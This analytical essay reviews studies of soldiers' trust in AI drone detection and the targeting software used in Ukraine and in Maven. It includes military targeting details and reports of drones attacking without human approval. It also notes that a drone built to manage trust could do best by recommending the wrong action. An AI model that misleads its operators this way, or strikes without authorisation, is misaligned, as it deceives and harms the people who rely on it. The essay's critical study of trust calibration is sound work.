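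The figures for rejecting correct advice have a similar problem, with larger consequences. The algorithm was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258. The researchers counted 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets refused nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count probably includes cases where a cadet's first answer was right and the advice confirmed it, so there was nothing to change. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, about 200 of the 229 "rejections" were agreements. The same calculation for the public removes about 410 of 718.

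On these assumptions, the cadets rejected correct advice about half the time when it would have helped, and the public about four fifths of the time. The cadets' estimate depends heavily on how many of their first answers were right, and rises to around 60% if the share was 70% instead of 77%. But it suggests that the identical 45% in the two groups is a coincidence of how cases were counted, and that cadets may have made better use of good advice as well as resisting bad advice.

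### What the cadets' advantage consists of

Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the cadets' results to their education, including what they learn about AI. The cadets scored 0.53 on the measure of AI knowledge, against 0.27 for the public. But in the researchers' statistical model, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, better-informed participants should have made this mistake less often.

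A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. With two possible answers, a practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have no reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, but people who have just got four out of five pictures right do. The difference between the groups remains when the statistical model includes practice scores, but five pictures measure skill only crudely, so the model can't fully separate skill from other effects of being a cadet.

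The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when chatbots had become familiar. Three years of seeing chatbots make things up could well affect how people respond to a machine's advice, which is what the experiment measures. Kahn and colleagues reply that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little, and that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. The second point is sound, but it doesn't address how people respond to advice. The cadets were also 72% male and all at one American academy, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a small amount of course credit.

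Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the young people in the public sample. The advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, because a soldier ought to give more weight to a system that has passed its tests. But the cadets' habit of relying on claims about testing helps them only if the claims are true, and such claims can be far off. The scores of the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program, for example, greatly overstated its accuracy.

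Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The sergeants and privates who carry small drones have not spent years at a military university.

### Israeli soldiers and strike recommendations

Evidence from serving personnel suggests that they trust machines too little, or at least less than they trust people. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of an AI system used to recommend targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy harm to civilians.

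In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim that soldiers will rubber-stamp a machine's targets so often that it risks becoming accepted without evidence. He also warns that his is a single study with clear limitations.

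The experiments compare a machine with a human source, so they show which source soldiers favoured, but not whether soldiers approved too many strikes or too few. A soldier who approved nine in ten bad recommendations from officers and eight in ten from a machine would favour the officers but still endanger civilians. Hesitating over a machine's recommendation to bomb a house full of people is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable as the officer. A commenter on Schneier's page also cautioned that personnel who know researchers are studying their decisions may take more care than they would at work.

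For designers of drone software, perhaps the most useful result is that the gap disappeared. An alarm that shows the picture, the time and the reason for the label gives a soldier something to assess besides the alarm's source. But more detail also makes advice more persuasive, so it helps the soldier only if it makes good advice easier to tell from bad. According to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how many they judged correctly.

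### Too much trust or too little

The three groups of researchers disagree about which error deserves more attention. Holbrook and colleagues warn of overtrust. Kahn and colleagues found that people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and Shereshevsky found aversion and no automation bias. The disagreement matters in practice because, as Kahn and colleagues note, international declarations on military AI call for states to train people against automation bias but contain much less about the opposite error.

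Comparing percentages across the experiments cannot show whether people trust machines too much or too little, because the experiments used different kinds of advice and none offered people a machine known to be good. In the drone game and the aircraft test, the advice was right or wrong at random, so anyone who could do better than guess would have done best to ignore it. Every change of mind in the drone game therefore counts as overtrust, even if it happened to be correct, and the game could not detect undertrust. In the aircraft test, a cadet who always ignored the algorithm would have followed the best policy but still have counted as averse to algorithms whenever it happened to be right.

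Cadets in the aircraft test also showed little aversion to algorithms in particular, changing their answers about as often after advice from an algorithm as after advice from a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people who kept their answers may have been confident in them rather than distrustful of the machine. In the larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that a well-tested human swayed people more than a well-tested algorithm did, but when the adviser was still in training, an algorithm swayed them more.

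Undertrust is clearer when the aid is good, as in the signal-detection experiment, where participants benefited much less from an accurate aid than they could have. The results are consistent with people giving a machine's advice a middling weight without knowing how good the machine is, which is too much for a random robot and too little for an excellent detector. Lee and See call this poor resolution. To correct it, soldiers would need to know how reliable a particular detector is in the landscape and at the height where they are using it. General warnings against trusting or doubting machines would not be enough.

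### Why the rates differ, and what carries over to operators

Once the rates are on a common basis, most of the remaining differences between the studies are ones a drone unit would recognise. The people who most often gave way had seen a picture for less than a second, among seven others, and did not know how good they were at the task. The cadets had a clear set of features to look for and had just learned from five practice pictures that they could use them. The robot in the drone game was a single partner that repeated its answer, while the aircraft test introduced a new adviser each round with one written sentence.

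Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real threat detection and that future studies should include soldiers and police officers. The closest situation in the field is that of an operator who glimpses a figure between two buildings, loses sight of it, and then reads the software's label. She may defer to the software more often than not. If she can turn the camera back or replay the last ten seconds, she is more like the cadets in the easier rounds.

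The cadets' results apply best to an operator with time, a good picture and practice at the task. They came from a survey that took about 12 minutes, and no one was tired or under fire. The survey tested responses to wrong advice but included no silent failures, so it provides no evidence on whether cadets would notice a gunman the software had missed.

The survey of nine countries did not study soldiers as a group, and it showed aircraft as drawings in an online questionnaire. Its results are most relevant to units receiving detection software for the first time, such as the supply brigade learning to use a reconnaissance drone. Soldiers in these units will range from people who have never thought about AI to people who use it daily, and they may respond differently to the same alarm. Practice with immediate feedback would probably reveal more about each soldier's reliance on the software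 than a questionnaire about AI, because it shows the soldier and the instructor when the soldier's own judgment is more accurate than the software's.

All three experiments also differ from a working drone in that participants had to answer before they saw the machine's answer. Detection software usually draws its box and label as soon as the object appears, so an operator may never form her own judgement. The measured rates of changing one's mind leave out people who would have been right alone but saw the label first. An interface could hold back the label until the operator has answered, which would add a few seconds, but the drone game suggests that this would not be enough by itself, because its participants always answered first and still deferred to the machine in most disagreements.

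## How trust falls after an error and what adjusts it

Participants in the drone game and the aircraft test had little chance to find out how good their adviser was. A patrol can find out suddenly, by walking into danger somewhere the drone reported clear. The soldiers then have to decide how much to trust the drone's next report. They may stop using a detector that is still better than their scouts, or keep relying on one whose mistake revealed a serious fault.

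### The bomb on the second floor

Kox and colleagues measured the effect of one such mistake with their house-search videos, in which a small drone scouts ahead and wrongly reports that the second floor is clear. The 64 civilians and 65 soldiers rated their trust from 1 to 6 three times in each house. They gave the first rating after the drone correctly warned of an obstacle, the second right after they met the thief or the smoking bomb, and the third after the drone reported the third floor clear but before they could see whether it was right.

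| Average trust (1 to 6) | After the correct warning | After the false all-clear | After the third report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Soldiers | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

By the last rating, civilians had regained about a third of the lost trust and soldiers about half. Civilians regained some trust even when the drone offered no apology or explanation. Kox and colleagues suggest that each additional second without a new danger reassured the civilians.

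In one of the two houses, the drone stated how certain it was of each report, giving 80% for the first warning, 70% for the false all-clear and 75% for the last report. Both groups trusted this drone slightly more than the other, by an average of 0.26 points among civilians and 0.19 among soldiers. Civilians rated the two drones almost equally on the first floor, before the mistake, but afterwards they rated the drone that gave percentages 0.43 points higher. The soldiers' ratings did not clearly show this pattern.

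Some of this forgiveness is reasonable, because people should be less surprised when an all-clear given with 70% certainty turns out to be wrong. But anyone who took the figure seriously would also have climbed the stairs more carefully, and the videos could not show whether participants would have done so. The researchers had written the percentages into the script, so the figures gave no information about how often the drone was right, yet they still raised trust.

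### What the apology achieved

Half of the participants heard an apology after the mistake. It gave the cause as a faulty signal from the infrared camera in one house and faulty object detection by another camera in the other, then added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." Civilians who heard the apology regained 0.80 points of trust, compared with 0.34 for those who did not. Among soldiers, the apology made no clear difference.

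Kox and colleagues think the wording may have sounded wrong to soldiers. In a discussion afterwards, a few said people in the military admit mistakes with phrases such as "I misjudged the situation" but rarely say "I am sorry". The researchers also cite an experiment in which an apology lowered trust, possibly because it drew attention to the error.

The difference could also be due to chance. Only 32 civilians and 35 soldiers heard the apology, and the researchers analysed the two samples separately, so a clear effect in one and an unclear effect in the other don't show that the samples differ. Military culture isn't the only possible cause either, because the soldiers were all men and slightly older, while nearly half of the civilians were women.

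Perhaps an army shouldn't want the apology to work, because an infrared camera that is faulty on the second floor is probably still faulty on the third. Civilians who heard about the fault had more reason to doubt the next all-clear than those who heard nothing, yet their trust rose more.

The questionnaire may partly explain this, since one of its eight statements was "The drone cares about my wellbeing". After hearing an apology, people may agree with this statement more strongly without believing that the drone will find the next bomb. Kox and colleagues combined the eight answers into one score, which can't separate belief that the drone means well from belief that it detects threats reliably.

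*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), an online experiment, found that compensation repaired trust better than the other responses it tested. A drone can't compensate anyone for failing to detect a bomb, but it could fly past again at another angle, which, unlike an apology, would provide evidence about the danger.

### Trust recovers without changing decisions

An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that an apology can restore trust without affecting what people intend to do. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 66 participants, mostly students, played soldiers returning to base with little ammunition and a four-legged robot. The robot first correctly reported enemies and advised them to take shelter. It then reported no enemies and advised them to move on, but an enemy attacked. Finally, it reported enemies again.

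After the attack, the robot said that its advice had been wrong. It also told one group that it had misclassified the enemy because the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon. It told a second group that it was really sorry, a third group both, and a fourth neither. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, had dropped from 5.06 to 4.01, and recovered to 4.44 on average after the robot's message. The increase was statistically significant only in the group that heard both the explanation and the regret, though the increase after regret alone was close to significance.

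This result is weaker than it looks because, by chance, the group that heard both had lost more trust before the message and so had more to regain. That group still ended with less trust than the group that heard neither.

Participants also rated how likely they were to follow each piece of advice. Their average was 5.85 out of 7 for the first alarm and 4.43 for the alarm after the attack, and neither the regret nor the explanation significantly changed this rating. The drop is surprising because the robot's mistake was a miss, and misses did not reduce compliance in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. However, the students in that experiment knew in advance that their aid's alarms were always true. A squad that has just met a gunman the drone failed to report may therefore be slower to take cover the next time the drone reports one. The study had no comparison group whose robot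 made no mistake, so something else, such as impatience to finish, may explain part of the drop.

### Faults and choices

A drone can also fail to warn someone because of a choice, such as a designer's decision to favour speed over safety. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared failures caused by error with failures caused by choice. Each of 44 students followed a guide, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, on two virtual reconnaissance missions. The guide was supposed to steer them round explosives, but in each mission one went off a few metres ahead. The guide then said either that its sensor had been too weak, or that it had taken the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the guide's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity from 1 to 5.

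| Rating | Guide's explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Quickest route | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Quickest route | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Quickest route | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

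The students forgave a fault more readily than a decision to expose them to danger. They rated the guide's ability higher after learning that its sensor was too weak to find the explosive. Some appear to have blamed the sensor rather than the guide, although the guide needs its sensor to lead people around explosives. Because an explanation followed every explosion, some of the recovery in trust might have happened without one.

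Students judged the human guide and the robot guide alike, which counts against the idea that people always judge machines more harshly for mistakes. But both guides were characters on a screen, and neither could get hurt.

An officer may set a drone's alarm threshold high to limit false alarms. If the drone misses a gunman as a result, nothing has malfunctioned. Soldiers who learn that the miss came from this choice may resent it more than one caused by a broken camera, and they may have a good case for changing the threshold.

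### The virtual-reality versions

Kox and colleagues designed the house search for virtual-reality headsets but moved it online during the pandemic. In a later headset version, reported in *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024), 54 participants searched houses while walking on a treadmill. Neither an explanation of the mistake nor a more human-like way of speaking significantly affected trust. Thomsen's student thesis on the headset house search, *NoRobot's perfect* (2022), also found no significant effects in preliminary data from 38 participants. Kox reports that technical problems and the overwhelming experience of virtual reality left the group's headset studies short of valid data, so they provide little evidence for or against an effect.

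In *Red or Blue Door* (2024), 75 participants searched a virtual maze with an autonomous drone and could follow or disregard its advice in each room. So few followed it that the researchers could not do their planned analysis. But in the drone game, most participants deferred to a robot that answered at random. Anyone who claims that people generally rely too much or too little on drones has to explain both results.

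Errors don't always reduce trust much. In two laboratory studies with 160 participants in total, Eder, Melhuish and Lemaignan found that a robot's errors had only a weak effect on both the trust people reported and the trust they showed in their behaviour.

### How much trust one mistake should cost

To judge whether soldiers lose too much trust after a mistake, one needs an estimate of how much they should lose. A model in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) gives a way to work it out. In its scenario, a drone searches a town for threats and advises a soldier whether to use an armoured vehicle, which is safe but slow. The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. The average of this distribution is

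Trust = α ÷ (α + β)

where α stands for good experience with the drone and β for bad experience. A success adds a certain weight to α, and a failure adds another weight to β. The researchers fit the starting values and both weights to each person.

Suppose a soldier's experience amounts to eight correct reports and two wrong ones, so trust is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. If a new mistake counts as much as a success, trust falls to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, and four correct reports restore it to 80%. If the mistake counts five times as much, trust falls to 8 ÷ 15, or 53%, and restoring it takes 20 correct reports. If the soldier's experience instead amounts to 80 correct reports and 20 wrong ones, a mistake that counts as much as a success lowers trust only from 80% to 79%.

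The participants in the house search had received one correct report and one wrong one from each drone, so it was sensible for their trust to fall steeply. A unit that has checked hundreds of reports should hardly react to one more mistake of a familiar kind, provided those reports came from similar conditions. If the unit has just moved from dry hills to jungle, its old record is a weaker guide to the detector's accuracy, and an early mistake there should affect trust more than the hundredth mistake in the hills.

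The model also shows a danger in programming a drone to manage trust. In the model, the soldier follows advice with a probability equal to the level of trust and otherwise does the opposite. When trust is below 50%, a drone programmed only to get the best outcome would therefore do best by recommending the wrong action. Designers can counter such problems by rewarding the software for gaining trust, as the researchers do, but this helps soldiers only if the software gains trust by being right.

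### Explaining a threat report

An explanation can improve decisions if it shows people which of the machine's reports to doubt. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, compared explanations that software generates for a robot scout. The robot can't directly observe whether a building is dangerous, so it calculates probabilities from its sensor readings and uses them to choose a recommendation. The software then puts some of this calculation into words.

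In the experiment summarised in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), each participant completed three missions with one version of a robot. Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one whose faulty camera left it unable to detect threats that require a camera. Some robots gave only their conclusion, such as that a place seemed safe. Others added a confidence level or listed what two or three of their sensors had found.

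The robot's ability and the type of explanation both affected trust, compliance and the share of correct decisions. With the faulty robot, participants who received better explanations made better decisions. This is stronger evidence that the explanations helped than a rise in trust would be, because the researchers could compare each decision with the right answer.

A likely reason is that a list of sensor readings allows people to locate the fault. If the robot reports that its camera saw no gunmen in a building and there is a gunman inside, the teammate can suspect the camera. She can then search for gunmen herself and still rely on the robot for chemical weapons. This is what Lee and See call functional specificity. A single confidence figure covers all the sensors at once, so it doesn't show which one has failed. (It can also be wrong, since detectors often give high scores to their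 mistakes.)

The same approach would be harder with a drone, because the robot's camera had the same fault throughout, while a drone's detector may miss people only when they lie still under trees. An explanation that nothing in the picture resembled a person would be true but useless. A more useful explanation would cover which parts of the street the camera could not see, how high the drone flew and how large a person would appear in the picture.

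Some explanations raise trust without improving decisions. Kox cites a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted and relied on a decision aid more after learning why it might make mistakes. Whether the extra reliance helps depends on how good the aid is. In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, 60 people did a simulated search-and-rescue task with software that adapted its explanations to their workload, performance or trust. The personalised explanations could increase satisfaction and trust compared with non-personalised ones, but they could also reduce performance. An army that chose between them using only a satisfaction survey might therefore pick explanations that make its soldiers worse at the task.

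### Displays of the machine's reasoning

A display can also show a machine's reasoning continuously instead of explaining single reports. Boyce, Chen and colleagues tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015). Forty-five students watched a simulated ground robot travel along a route and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only the robot's current status. Another also saw the hazards and favourable areas that influenced its decisions, and a third saw all of this plus its predicted status and how uncertain the prediction was.

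On one trust survey, trust rose only in the group that saw the reasoning without the predictions. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. The abstract concludes that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness, but the results support at most the claim about trust, and only for students. The experiment didn't ask participants to accept or overrule the robot, so it can't show whether the extra trust would have led to better decisions.

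Kox cites a more encouraging result by Wright and colleagues, who found that insight into a machine's reasoning appeared to reduce automation bias and improve performance. The results may differ because people can use a machine's reasons when deciding whether to follow its advice, but may have no use for them when only watching a robot.

### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

The most direct remedy for badly calibrated trust is to tell people how often the machine is right. In an automated-driving experiment that Kox and colleagues cite, drivers who could see the car's level of uncertainty spent more time on other tasks, yet took back control faster when they had to. The information improved drivers' behavior as well as their feelings. It changed continually as the car drove, which may be why it helped them decide when to pay attention.

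Devices for telling friend from foe show why a soldier needs to know how often a device fails. In a common design, the soldier points a device at a figure and it sends a signal that a friendly soldier's equipment answers. If there is no answer, the figure may be an enemy, a civilian or a comrade whose equipment has failed. Suppose that half of the figures are friendly and that nobody else's equipment can answer. If 99% of friendly equipment works, a figure that doesn't answer has a 1% chance of being a comrade. If only 80% works, the chance is 17%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a soldier can't tell them apart without knowing the failure rate.

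A soldier can't judge from the failure rate alone how likely a silent figure is to be friendly, because that also depends on the share of friendly figures in the area. Where 90% are friendly, the chance that a silent figure is friendly rises to 8% with the better equipment and 64% with the worse. Few soldiers could calculate this while aiming a rifle. Displaying the probability for the current area would help, but the system would need an estimate of how many friendly soldiers are nearby.

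Earlier experiments also suggest that briefings have limits. Dixon and colleagues told their students how the gauge aid would err, and the students still accepted about a third of its false alarms. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, although its advice was no better. Soldiers respond to claims about reliability, so an outdated figure may do more harm than none. Commanders also cannot assume that soldiers will notice when a figure has become outdated. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people had trouble recognizing and understanding such changes in virtual reality.

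### Training that includes failures

Soldiers who train with a drone may never see it miss anything. Suppose a detector misses 10% of armed people and an exercise includes ten role-players with rifles. If the misses are independent, the drone has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of finding all ten. About a third of squads would therefore finish the exercise without seeing a miss, and would see their first on a real patrol. The exercise would need 29 role-players to give a squad a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

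Instructors can avoid this by staging failures. They could ask a role-player in earth-coloured clothes to lie still under a tree, let the drone report the area clear, and then have him stand up. This would teach soldiers that the drone can be wrong and which all-clears to doubt. They would also experience their first false all-clear when nobody is in danger.

Staged failures can also mislead soldiers. If the drone misses half of the role-players because the instructors chose the hardest hiding places, they may conclude that it misses half of all gunmen and stop using it. Instructors therefore have to say how often such hard cases occur, or include enough ordinary ones for soldiers to see the difference. Repeated practice with feedback would probably work better than a single staged failure, because one vivid mistake can reduce trust far more than it should.

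The US Army has begun to collect evidence that could show how far soldiers adjust their trust to the performance they see from a drone. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at which 18 soldiers used a drone to drop training rounds on fixed targets. The researchers placed them in three groups of six, whose drones performed with different levels of success. The soldiers rated their trust before training, after it and after using the drone. The event ended when all three drones had broken. Groups this small would reveal only large differences in trust, and the researchers were still analysing the data when they published.

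### How armies measure calibrated trust

Mezzacappa and colleagues studied 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events, including this one. The researchers work for a US Army laboratory that contributes to a Pentagon centre, founded in 2023, for measuring calibrated trust in AI. The events ranged from a tabletop wargame to three weeks of mock combat by day and night. Most of the machines were armed drones and armed four-legged robots, so soldiers may judge a surveillance drone differently.

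The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from studies of civilians or of young military personnel with little field experience. With help from soldiers at West Point, they asked whether respondents would prefer the machine or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire, staying concealed and avoiding friendly fire. In the mock combat, 11 members of a platoon answered before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the company's missions. Repeating the survey can show when trust changed, which a single survey at the end can't.

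The questionnaire did not work as intended. Mezzacappa and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers rise and fall together, on data from three of the events, in which 67 soldiers took part. This produced four groups of questions. The first covered whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but the answers ran opposite to what one would expect. They conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and attribute part of the problem to questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

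Even a good questionnaire would show only how much soldiers trust a drone, not whether a rating of 4 out of 5 is too high or too low for that particular drone. Soldiers could instead estimate how many of its next ten alarms will be right, which an instructor can compare with the drone's record.

Any comparison of soldiers' trust with a drone's actual accuracy has to treat each condition separately. Suppose 90% of a drone's alarms are correct by day and 40% at dusk. One soldier expects 65% to be correct at any hour, while another expects 90% by day and 40% at dusk. If an exercise has equal numbers of alarms in both conditions, both soldiers' average estimates are exactly right, but only the second soldier knows that accuracy drops at dusk and can use that to decide when to send scouts.

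Mezzacappa and colleagues also recorded behaviour, with body cameras on operators and audio recorders on both operators and commanders. In an exercise, unlike on a real patrol, the instructors know where the role-players are, so they can compare how often soldiers follow the drone when it is right and when it is wrong. A soldier who follows 90% of correct alarms and 85% of false ones is barely telling them apart, whatever the trust score. For all-clears, the recordings would have to show whether soldiers still searched the places where the drone had reported nothing.

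## How soldiers use drone detections in war and in exercises

In a war, unlike in an exercise, nobody has a list of where the threats were. Most public information about detection software in combat comes from ministries and manufacturers, who have reasons to praise it, and from the few operators who talk to reporters. Much of it concerns Ukraine, where soldiers use two kinds of software that news reports often treat as the same. One kind searches reconnaissance video for targets, and the other steers an attack drone into a target.

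### Searching reconnaissance video in Ukraine

RFE/RL's *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (2026) describes Delta, a system that lets Ukrainian soldiers follow the fighting live on a phone or tablet. Its video module, Vezha, streams drone video, and software called Avengers marks enemy equipment in it. According to *Smart weapons*, an August 2026 article by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Avengers detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in the video, taking 2.2 seconds per object. Janes, also relying on the ministry, reports that the Ukrainian system now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry's figure for 2025, in *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, was half that.

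The 70% figure measures recall, and the ministry gives no false-alarm rate with it. An operator therefore knows that the software misses about three vehicles in ten, but not how many of the boxes it draws are false alarms. The figure covers equipment and not people, who are harder to detect. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* traces both the 70% and the 2.2 seconds to a ministry report from 2025, so either a year of new training pictures has not changed the software's performance or nobody has published a new measurement. The 2.2 seconds covers only the software's processing, and a person still has to look at the box and decide what is in it.

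Other software analyses photographs after the drone has landed. *AI capable of detecting camouflaged Russian positions developed in Ukraine* (Miroshnychenko, 2025) describes Clarity, a program that several branches of the Ukrainian forces use. A photographic drone covers ground up to 20 km deep and returns with 1,500 to 2,000 pictures. According to the maker, analysts need up to six hours to go through them, or 11 to 14 seconds per picture, while Clarity needs 20 to 30 minutes. It highlights the pictures that deserve attention, and a person writes the final report. The ministry claims that AI saves its analysts up to 90% of the time they spend finding signs of the enemy (RBC-Ukraine, *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу*, 2026).

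Neither claim includes a count of what the analysts no longer find. Clarity's maker trained it on 100,000 images from open sources, particularly YouTube, and then asked soldiers where it needed to improve. Units tend to post videos of positions they found, so the best-hidden positions are probably rare among these images. If analysts skip the pictures that Clarity leaves unmarked, they are trusting it not to have missed anything in most of the area the drone covered.

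Officials consistently describe the same division of labour. Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at the ministry, told UNITED24 Media for *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the software detects a target and recommends engagement, and the operator decides. Soldiers can learn from this who is responsible for pressing the button, but not how long the operator looks at the picture first or whether anyone else sees it.

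### Steering an attack drone

The second kind of software helps a drone that carries explosives to reach its target. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the usual method, called last-mile targeting. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it even after jamming cuts the link. The pilot finds and identifies the object himself and depends on the software to follow it. If he mistakenly selects a truck that has already burned out, the drone will still fly into it.

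Newer versions also search the picture for targets. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) reports an analysis by the German newspaper Bild of strike videos from a National Guard corps near Pokrovsk. Green boxes mark possible targets, and purple boxes mark those the software has already recognised. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the box turns red. The article doesn't explain what turns a green box purple, which an operator would need to know before trusting the purple boxes more.

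Approving a target may be the pilot's last chance to catch a mistake. For a large-scale test that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. At 100 km/h, a drone flies 500 m in 18 seconds. With the 8.8 mm lens from the earlier example, a vehicle 3 m wide spans about 22 pixels at that distance, and a person spans fewer than four. The pilot would see the target much more clearly a few seconds later, but the link may have dropped by then.

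Six of the seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. A module that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, so a pass is weak evidence of the exact hit rate. The ministry also describes only an armoured target, with no harmless vehicle that a drone should leave alone. The test measured how well the modules follow and hit a target, so an army that bought them on this evidence would still have to find out how well they recognise targets.

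Manufacturers' hit rates have the same limit. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes such modules, told the Kyiv Independent that in preliminary results, one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with them. In Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which relays that magazine's reporting, a drone commander known as Michael disputes the comparison, saying a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment can also reach 80%. Both may be right, since the benefit depends on the pilot's skill and how heavy the jamming is.

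These modules have spread quickly. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), their large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on drones that strike supply roads far behind the front. They have spread partly because of their price, with the cheapest Fourth Law module costing US$150, according to *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (The Strategist, 2026). The ministry counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use for strikes and wants every drone at the front to have such software. It also reports that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it does not give the starting number or the number of failures.

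### What operators trust and what they leave switched off

Operators mostly complain about recognition. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, says in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes a glinting puddle for a vehicle, so his operators double-check its target locks. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, from spring 2026, an officer of Ukraine's drone forces describes the opposite error. Software trained on a great deal of footage of Russian tanks in fields "still misses quite a lot of stuff that people are able to see", and double-checking locks does not catch these misses.

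In the same article, Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, says his model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. The percentages he showed above each vehicle are confidence scores, which may not match how often the labels are correct.

Pilots speak more favorably of guidance. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters in November 2025 that without guidance he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. Others had been less impressed. Michael's unit found its tests inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from the background, and a pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press in September 2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech". These few interviews can't show what most operators think, because the software has changed since then and units differ in equipment and terrain.

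A speaker in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) calls it super that the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the operator may not even see it. This is also a reason for caution, because an operator who can't see the target can't check the square against the picture. He can either wait until the drone is closer, if the link holds, or trust the detection.

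Soldiers and manufacturers have been most reluctant to let software fire by itself. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (GZERO Media, March 2025) that every branch of the forces she had spoken to distrusted the technology. A drone could already find and attack a target alone, but units didn't allow this because the technology made too many mistakes and raised too many false alarms. DevDroid, which makes remotely controlled machine guns, can enable automatic firing but leaves it off. One of its staff told the BBC in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that the software might not tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since they may wear the same uniform.

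Russian forces may also have turned off the AI guidance of their Lancet attack drones, according to an independent analysis from February 2024 reported by Breaking Defense. The evidence came from videos of operators' screens, where boxes and a "target locked" message had often appeared, so the reasons are unknown.

In at least one reported case, drones attacked without human approval. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten drones instructed to destroy everything they encountered flew towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier and killed two Russian soldiers. The journal calls the attack a one-off.

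### Maven, from drone video to the war with Iran

The American system Maven began in 2017 by drawing boxes around objects in drone video. It now puts detections from drones, satellites and other sensors on a shared map, where staff choose targets and match them with units that can attack. Many users therefore see only a symbol for a detection that another person or program has already accepted.

In a 2024 study, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did work comparable to that of more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison made Maven famous. However, the corps had practised with the software in exercises, while the 2003 headquarters was at war and had older computers and radios. The comparison also covers only the amount of work done,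 not how many targets the staff identified correctly in either case.

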